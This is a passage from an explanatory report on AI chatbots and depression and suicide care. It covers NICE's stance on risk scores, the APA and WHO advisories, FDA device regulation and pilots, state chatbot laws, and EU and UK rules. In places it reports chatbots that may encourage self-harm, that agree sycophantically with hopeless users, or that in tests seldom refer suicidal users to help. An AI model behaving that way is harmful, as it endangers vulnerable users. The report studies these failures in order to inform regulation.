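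### Why NICE rejects risk scores

NICE's *Self-harm* (2024) covers people who have injured or poisoned themselves, whatever their intention. It recommends that staff do not use risk scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. NICE published the guideline in 2022 and last reviewed it in August 2024, without changing its recommendations for clinicians. It isn't mandatory, but professionals should take it fully into account.

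One reason is that few of the people whom these tools flag go on to die by suicide. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked professional bodies to follow NICE, put the tools' positive predictive value below 5%. (It added that they are wrong over 95% of the time, which is true only of the people they flag.)

The larger problem is people whom clinicians wrongly consider safe. NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary of NHS England guidance, reports that clinicians had judged 80% of people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services to be at low risk when they last saw them. The invented figures below show how this can happen even with a tool that works fairly well.

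| Tool's verdict | People | Die by suicide | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Low risk | 9,500 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

People in the high-risk group are almost five times as likely to die as people in the low-risk group, so the tool does distinguish higher from lower risk. But a service that treated only the high-risk group would turn away 80 of the 100 people who were going to die, because the low-risk group is much bigger. In real services, the 80% figure may also make clinicians' judgement look worse than it was, since patients they consider high-risk tend to get more care, which may prevent some deaths.

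Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, dispute NICE's position, objecting that its review included very little evidence and drew conclusions too strong for it. A newer tool might well predict risk better than the old scales. One study listed in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* found that most of those scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of the risk, and some did considerably worse. But better prediction would answer only part of the case against using scores this way, because someone who has just hurt themselves needs help now, whether or not they will do it again.

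An AI score that decides who can speak to a counsellor would have the same faults as the scales. A safety classifier that shows a crisis number when someone writes about suicide is easier to defend, because it responds to what the person has said and doesn't reduce the help available to anyone it misses. An app conflicts with NICE guidance when it withholds help because of a low score or ends the conversation because of a high one.

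### Questions and plans

NICE asks for a mental health professional to assess someone as soon as possible after they have self-harmed, instead of relying on a score. The professional explores the person's history, present circumstances, upcoming events and sources of support, and tries to understand with them why they self-harmed. If worries about safety remain, someone should follow up within 48 hours.

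Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to structure their questions about suicide. The short version asks whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought of killing themselves. If the answer to the second question is yes, it also asks whether they have considered how, have any intention of acting, and have worked out a plan. It ends by asking everyone about past suicidal behaviour.

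A chatbot could ask these questions, and each answer would give it something to respond to, unlike a score of 0.8. But many versions of the scale sort the answers into low, moderate and high risk, and a service that used those categories to ration treatment would be doing what NICE advises against. Saltz and Leibowicz report a wider debate about such labels: people labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and people labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may come to harm in the mental health system.

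A safety plan doesn't depend on a prediction. Under NICE's guideline, the person keeps the plan and decides which relatives and professionals see it. It should be within reach in a crisis, so a phone is a good place to keep it. It is harder for an app to detect when the plan won't work, for example because the sister the person means to call works nights.

The most useful comparison for a general chatbot may be with what NICE asks of teachers and prison staff. They should treat the person with compassion, quickly find out how badly hurt and how distressed they are, check for immediate danger, seek advice from a health professional and make sure the person knows where to get help. Teachers are not expected to provide therapy or estimate the odds of suicide. Unlike a chatbot, though, a teacher can stay in the room until help arrives.

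### Bereavement

Most mourners need no treatment, and the World Health Organization's 2013 guidelines on stress-related conditions advise against offering structured psychological treatment to all bereaved people without a mental disorder. They also advise against giving such people benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. NICE's 2004 guidance on cancer care describes three levels of support. Everyone should get information about grief, and most people then manage with family and friends. Some also want a volunteer or a support group, and a minority need a specialist.

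To identify prolonged grief disorder, a clinician may start with a grief questionnaire such as the PG-13-R, but then has to check the diagnostic criteria in an interview. The PHQ-9 can't replace this assessment because it has no question about longing for the person who died.

The best-supported treatment is a talking therapy aimed at the grief itself, often lasting about 16 sessions. The person retells the story of the death, returns to places they have avoided and begins to plan a life without the one who died. Shear, Reynolds and colleagues (2016) tested it in a trial with 395 adults. About 83% of those who had the therapy and a placebo pill improved substantially, compared with 55% of those who had only the placebo. Adding an antidepressant to the therapy didn't help the grief further, but it eased symptoms of depression.

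An app can therefore fail a mourner by doing too much or too little. It might enrol a woman widowed five weeks ago in treatment she doesn't need. Or it might only chat every evening with a man whose wife died two years ago, when he has a disorder that a therapist could treat.

### Guidance on AI itself

The main advice in the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is that people may use chatbots and wellness apps alongside professional care, but not in place of it. It asks developers of mental health products to:

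- have independent auditors check safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release
- have people regularly review a representative sample of conversations
- build crisis referral that they have rigorously tested and that gives contact details for human help straight away
- discourage dependence by prompting users to take breaks, making the chatbot less human-like and limiting its memory

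Following the advice on memory can make suicide risk harder to detect. A chatbot that forgets everything may be harder to get attached to, but it can't connect an odd request with what the user said about suicide a week earlier. OpenAI introduced its safety summaries to make that connection. Keeping only brief notes about risk might limit attachment while still allowing the chatbot to recognize warning signs, though the association doesn't discuss this.

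The advice to use chatbots only alongside a professional is also of little use to people who don't have one. The American Psychological Association lists unaffordable and unavailable care among the reasons people turn to chatbots. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey in which 89% of US psychologists said in April 2026 that chatbots may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Yet 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

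The association published a guide for users alongside the survey. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the guide accepts uses such as organising one's thoughts or preparing for an appointment. It also suggests asking the chatbot to challenge one's thinking. That could reduce sycophancy, but a person in despair may be the least likely to ask to be challenged.

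WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports the recommendations of a workshop of more than 30 experts, which carry less weight than a formal WHO guideline. The experts want governments to treat the use of generative AI, including general chatbots not designed for therapy, as a public mental health concern. They also want developers and regulators to monitor long-term effects such as emotional dependence, and people who have lived with mental illness to help design the tools. They start from the fact that people already rely on these tools, while the psychologists' association concentrates on telling people which ones not to rely on.

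Neither document specifies how good a crisis response has to be. Caroline Figueroa, who helped organise the workshop and sat on the association's advisory panel, told WHO that the field urgently needs a consensus on crisis referral. The VERA-MH scoring guide by Belli and colleagues is more concrete. It covers whether a chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, responds supportively and makes the limits of AI clear. The team took public comments for 60 days, but the guide comes from a mental health company, and no professional body has made it a standard.

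### One app, judged by these standards

A hypothetical app analyses each user's weekly voice message. Anyone with a high depression score starts a six-week course with a counselling chatbot. A second score estimates suicide risk. Users who score high for suicide risk get a crisis number and lose access to the chatbot, while those who score low are never asked about suicide. One user, a 58-year-old man whose wife died four months ago, scores high for depression and low for suicide risk.

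Under the USPSTF's standard, his depression score should lead to a diagnosis before treatment, but the app went straight to treatment. He may be depressed, or he may be grieving normally, in which case the WHO's 2013 guidelines would not support putting him on a course. It is too early to diagnose prolonged grief disorder under either diagnostic manual. His low suicide score does not justify avoiding the subject of suicide, and if he had scored high, the app would have taken away his counsellor when he was most in danger. The psychologists' association would want independent auditors to check the app before release and a professional to be involved in his care. Given what happened with the online skills training, the course also needs a trial that measures suicide attempts as well as PHQ-9 scores.

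The developer could fix much of this by using the scores only to start a conversation. After a high depression score, the app would offer the user the PHQ-9, ask whether they have lost someone and ask directly about suicide. It would then book them an appointment at a clinic that has agreed to take its referrals. It would also ask low scorers about suicide if anything they said raised concern. Whatever a user's score, the app would not cut them off, and if they wanted a safety plan, it would help them start one and finish it with a clinician.

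The guideline writers would still disagree about the weekly voice test. USPSTF's reasoning could support it if the test proved accurate enough and the clinic had room for more patients, while the Canadian task force would probably object to testing everybody. If the clinic had no room, USPSTF's reasoning wouldn't support screening either. The app could still talk with people who came to it in distress, but there would be little reason to screen everyone else for depression.

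## Which laws and medical-device rules apply?

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, but a general chatbot that depressed people use as a therapist usually isn't. The US regulator, the FDA, has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Several US states have passed their own laws, which differ in what they regulate.

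### Why intended use matters

Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent a disease, as the FDA explained to its advisers in 2025. The definition excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The three hypothetical products below could all run on the same language model.

| How the company describes the product | Probable status under US device law |
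|---|---|
| "Treats major depression in adults with cognitive behavioural therapy" | A medical device that needs FDA authorisation |
| "Helps you unwind and build healthy habits" | A wellness product outside the device rules |
| "Helps you write, plan and learn" | A general chatbot, not a device |

Even if all three gave the same reply to the same message from a man with major depression, only the first company would have had to show the FDA that the reply was safe.

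The FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk software, even though it meets the definition of a device. A company can't avoid the rules just by adding a disclaimer, because the FDA can also consider its advertising and other statements.

At an FDA meeting in November 2025, speakers disagreed about whether the line between wellness and medicine makes sense. Diana Zuckerman, a health policy researcher, objected that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, according to the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that wellness products like the company's app Ash are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them.

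Slingshot AI's own audit gives Zuckerman some support, since it found people at risk of suicide or self-injury among Ash's users despite the wellness label.

### The FDA's hypothetical prescription chatbot

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical chatbot that provides therapy at home. It is intended for people aged 22 or over who aren't seeing a therapist. In the scenario, a patient with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so the patient's doctor prescribes the chatbot.

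According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought such a chatbot could give people earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas. But members worried that it would miss cues a human therapist would notice. They wanted trials to analyse false negatives, which would include suicidal patients the chatbot failed to identify. A trial that reported only the average fall in PHQ-9 depression scores would not reveal these cases.

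The committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. The patient and clinician should also have a plan in case the symptoms get worse. Members suggested a button in the app that would let the patient reach emergency services or other support with one tap.

They also advised developers to avoid using a waiting list as the comparison in trials, exclude as few people as possible, and measure how well patients function in daily life as well as their symptoms. The Therabot trial would have fallen short on at least two of these points, since it used a waiting list and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts.

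The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, and the committee became much more cautious:

- **For people who already have a diagnosis:** members would consider this only for mild depression, with strong evidence that the chatbot works as well unsupervised as it does under supervision.
- **For people without a diagnosis:** the chatbot would have to diagnose them itself, which includes ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts. Members thought current AI could not do this reliably.
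- **For several conditions at once:** members considered this the riskiest option, because each added condition gives the chatbot more ways to miss something.

The committee was also strongly uncomfortable with children or teenagers using such a product without a clinician. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA.

Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that a company might use a chatbot's FDA authorisation as a shield, making it harder for people the chatbot had harmed to seek compensation. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when their product directly causes harm.

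### Autonomy and consequence

In August 2026, the FDA invited comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. The agency's web page for the paper says that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk on two axes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The first is autonomy, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting with or without supervision. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. The table applies both axes to four invented products.

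| What the product does | Autonomy | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clinician a depression score | Information | The clinician may overlook a patient, but can still ask questions |
| Tells a patient whether to see a doctor | Directs action | A suicidal patient may stay at home |
| Provides therapy that a clinician reviews | Supervised action | The clinician may notice in time |
| Diagnoses and treats depression alone | Autonomous action | Possibly nobody notices |

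A company would need stronger evidence for a product further along either axis. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need tighter controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. This seems especially true of depression, because someone who believes his life is hopeless would struggle to notice that a chatbot is wrong to agree.

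The FDA might assess products before sale roughly as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by a check in clinical conditions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Monitoring therapy chatbots after release may be a poor substitute for evidence gathered beforehand. Monitoring can quickly reveal bad replies, but few companies will have enough patients to detect a change in suicides. The FDA may also need new legal powers to carry out some of its monitoring ideas, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

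The FDA took comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported using two axes but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful products (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

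### An unauthorised therapy chatbot in Medicare

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published on 20 November 2026, reports that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised that the FDA granted their chatbots a status that speeds up review, but that status doesn't guarantee authorisation.

Some patients can nevertheless get therapy from an AI product under an FDA pilot scheme. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes how a company can ask the agency not to enforce the authorisation requirement while the company collects patient data. The device must be used alongside clinician-supervised treatment and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects the company to seek authorisation later, and may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

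In August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. SonderMind's app supplements therapy or medication. Both companies can offer their products through a new Medicare payment scheme.

According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), Unpacked uses one set of models to check each thing the patient says and route anyone at risk to a human. A general language model then drafts a reply, which a second set of models checks before the patient hears it. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment.

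Limbic also has better evidence than most of its competitors. In a randomised study with 227 volunteers, 22 clinicians rated therapy sessions without knowing whether a human or an AI had led them. On a standard measure of therapist competence, sessions led by language models with Limbic's added software scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the same models alone. The sessions with Limbic's software also scored higher than those led by human therapists. But each volunteer had only one session, none reported being at risk of self-harm, and the study did not test whether anyone's depression improved.

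Innolitics places Unpacked near the "limited" end of the consequence axis, partly because it excludes people with suicidal thoughts. That placement may be too optimistic, because staff in Therabot's trial had to intervene over safety concerns despite a similar exclusion.

Limbic's model for detecting risk had an F1 score of 0.69. If its sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, it would miss about three in ten risky messages. The share of patients overlooked could be much lower, because a patient may send several such messages and clinicians may notice what the model misses. Data from the pilot could help estimate that share.

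### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against general chatbots and companion apps that the FDA doesn't regulate. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to explain how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they limit harm to children and teenagers and inform parents of the risks.

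The inquiry is a study and does not accuse any company of wrongdoing. DLA Piper (2025) explains that such studies are not for enforcement, but that the FTC could use what it learns in later cases over unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's power to bring those cases is better suited to false claims, such as a companion app being advertised as a therapist, than to poor care from a chatbot whose company made no promises about it.

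### What the states require

State laws take two main approaches, according to *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026). Some reserve therapy for licensed professionals, while others treat chatbots as consumer products. The table compares five of the earliest laws.

| Law | Who is covered | What it bans or restricts | Crisis protocol or reporting | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
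| Illinois, August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed therapists other than physicians | AI therapy without a licensed professional; therapists may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions | None | Professional regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, July 2025 | AI providers, clinicians and public schools | AI products that offer professional mental health care; AI acting as a school counsellor | None | Health agency and licensing boards; up to $15,000 per violation for products |
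| Utah, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots | Selling identifiable health data; some advertising | Voluntary, but a company that adopts safety measures gains a legal defence | Consumer protection agency; up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York, November 2025 | AI companions | Operating without telling users, at the start and every three hours, that they are talking to AI | Must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |
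| California SB 243, January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Sexual content for known minors | Must have a protocol for suicidal users; annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

A company can comply with one state's law by doing something that another state forbids. A therapy chatbot that follows Utah's rules would need changes to operate legally in Nevada. Unpacked may face a similar problem in Illinois, where licensed therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients, even under supervision. Aldhalimi notes that the Illinois law has no exception for tools the FDA has reviewed, so a Medicare patient in Chicago might be unable to use a service that the FDA has allowed into Medicare.

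The Illinois law also leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist does not risk the penalty that a psychologist would for using a forbidden AI tool with the same patient. Nevada's law covers both professions. A bill pending in New York would add restrictions like those in Illinois, with penalties of up to $50,000.

California's reports will count how often companies referred users to crisis services, but they won't show whether anyone called.

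### The laws of 2026

Legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to the *Supplementary Report* (2026) written for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Several proposals, including those in Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington, followed California's model. Most require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human and to refer users in a crisis to help. They also tend to forbid it from posing as a licensed professional. Most of the new state laws start in 2027 or later, according to Legis1, so it is too early to judge their effects.

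JCOTS points out that this model's long lists of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots, and that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are hard to interpret when no technical agency is responsible for clarifying them. It also notes that attorneys general often have too few staff to check compliance.

Some proposals went further, such as a Virginia Senate bill that has not become law. It would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis, which could have caused many needless police visits. It would also have required companies to report any death or suicide attempt linked to their chatbot within 15 days. These reports would help researchers estimate how often chatbots cause harm, without the same danger to users.

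States can also use older laws. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Kentucky had sued the company in January, in what Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* describes as the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. Among other things, Kentucky alleged that some of the characters gave children mental health advice without a professional degree.

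### Can the federal government override these laws?

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, though it could override state chatbot laws. One bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from making their own rules on the subjects it covers. Another, the KIDS Act, passed the House of Representatives and would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take a break. A third, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions.

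The definitions in these bills matter as much as the requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) quotes one bill that covers software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. This definition would cover Replika but probably not ChatGPT, even when someone has used it as a therapist for months.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order from December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from regulating AI. After the department joined a case against Colorado's general AI law, the state moved to replace the law with a weaker one. Aldhalimi warns that the same could happen to the chatbot laws in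 Utah, New York and Nevada.

The order makes an exception for child safety, and the White House's March 2026 plan for AI legislation also supports rules to protect children, according to National Law Review. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of the exception. Adults may get less protection as a result, although many people in crisis are adults, including Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29.

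Companies could also argue that chatbot laws violate the right to free speech. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to hear speech as well as to speak, which could limit how far a state can restrict chatbots' replies. Rules about disclosure and crisis referral may be easier to defend than a ban.

### Europe and Britain

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

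The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. A chatbot sold to treat depression would probably be high-risk for this reason, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because depressed people use it. Aldhalimi suggests that chatbots offering therapeutic advice may be high-risk, but that would depend largely on what their makers intend them for.

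The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a person's voice or face. Employers and schools may not use it except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret the exception narrowly and don't allow employers to use such systems to detect depression. An EU employer who used Kintsugi's publicly released technology to screen staff phone calls would probably be breaking the law. Text isn't biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover software that analyses only the words in an employee's emails, but data protection law would still apply.

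Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally classed as high-risk rather than banned. It's unclear whether a depression detector in a clinic counts as emotion recognition, since depression is an illness rather than an emotion. This may matter little in practice, because a detector sold for diagnosis would probably be high-risk as a medical device anyway. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, and these could still change.

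The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, and the rules for those in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A separate requirement to tell people when they are talking to AI was due to start in August 2026. Clinics that use emotion recognition will also have to inform the people it analyses, so a detector that works without patients' knowledge would be hard to use lawfully if it counted as emotion recognition.

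Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for and what it does. An app that only displays general advice about low mood is unlikely to be a device, but one that analyses a user's answers to diagnose or treat depression probably is. Britain still uses older classification rules than the EU, and these put much medical software in the lowest class, for which companies can certify their own products. A therapy app could therefore face less outside scrutiny in Britain than in the EU.

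### Should AI therapy be banned?

Supporters of a ban argue that therapy is a skilled profession and that someone must be accountable for mistakes, as licensed therapists are. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisers that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. The Therabot trial had already found a benefit, though staff closely supervised the chatbot. A ban on advertising AI therapy is also fairly easy to enforce, because regulators can start by checking the advertisements.

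The main argument against a ban is that it removes products designed for mental health while leaving general chatbots available. Aldhalimi cites an estimate that about 40% of adolescents who need mental health care receive none. She also worries that the Illinois law will make clinicians reluctant to use AI even for permitted tasks, such as paperwork, when staff are already in short supply.

Fortune (2025) reported that Ash responded to the Illinois ban by blocking users in the state and urging them to email their legislators, arguing that the state had banned apps like Ash but not the unregulated chatbots it had meant to regulate. Another app, Earkick, stayed available after it stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started calling it a chatbot for self-care. A ban can therefore change how a product is described without making its replies safer.

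No study appears to have measured what happened to the users Ash turned away. Any who switched to one of the better general chatbots may not have been much worse off in a crisis, since those chatbots referred suicidal users to help in most test conversations. Users were probably worse off if they switched to a companion app. Researchers could compare chatbot use and emergency visits in Illinois with those in neighbouring states, but so few people used Ash that any effect might be too small to detect.

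JCOTS prefers rules for every chatbot that people might confide in, whatever its maker calls it. Companies then couldn't avoid the rules by relabelling their chatbots, but the rules would work only if companies obeyed them. In MIRROR-Eval's tests, Character.AI and Replika seldom referred simulated suicidal users to help. The tests took place after the New York and California laws had taken effect, but the simulated users were in Singapore, so the results don't show that either company broke those laws.

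A state could also ban AI therapy except for products the FDA has authorised. The FDA has authorised none, so for now this would ban the same products as a complete ban. But it would give companies a reason to run the trials the FDA's advisers asked for, whereas the Illinois law keeps a product off the market however well it performs.
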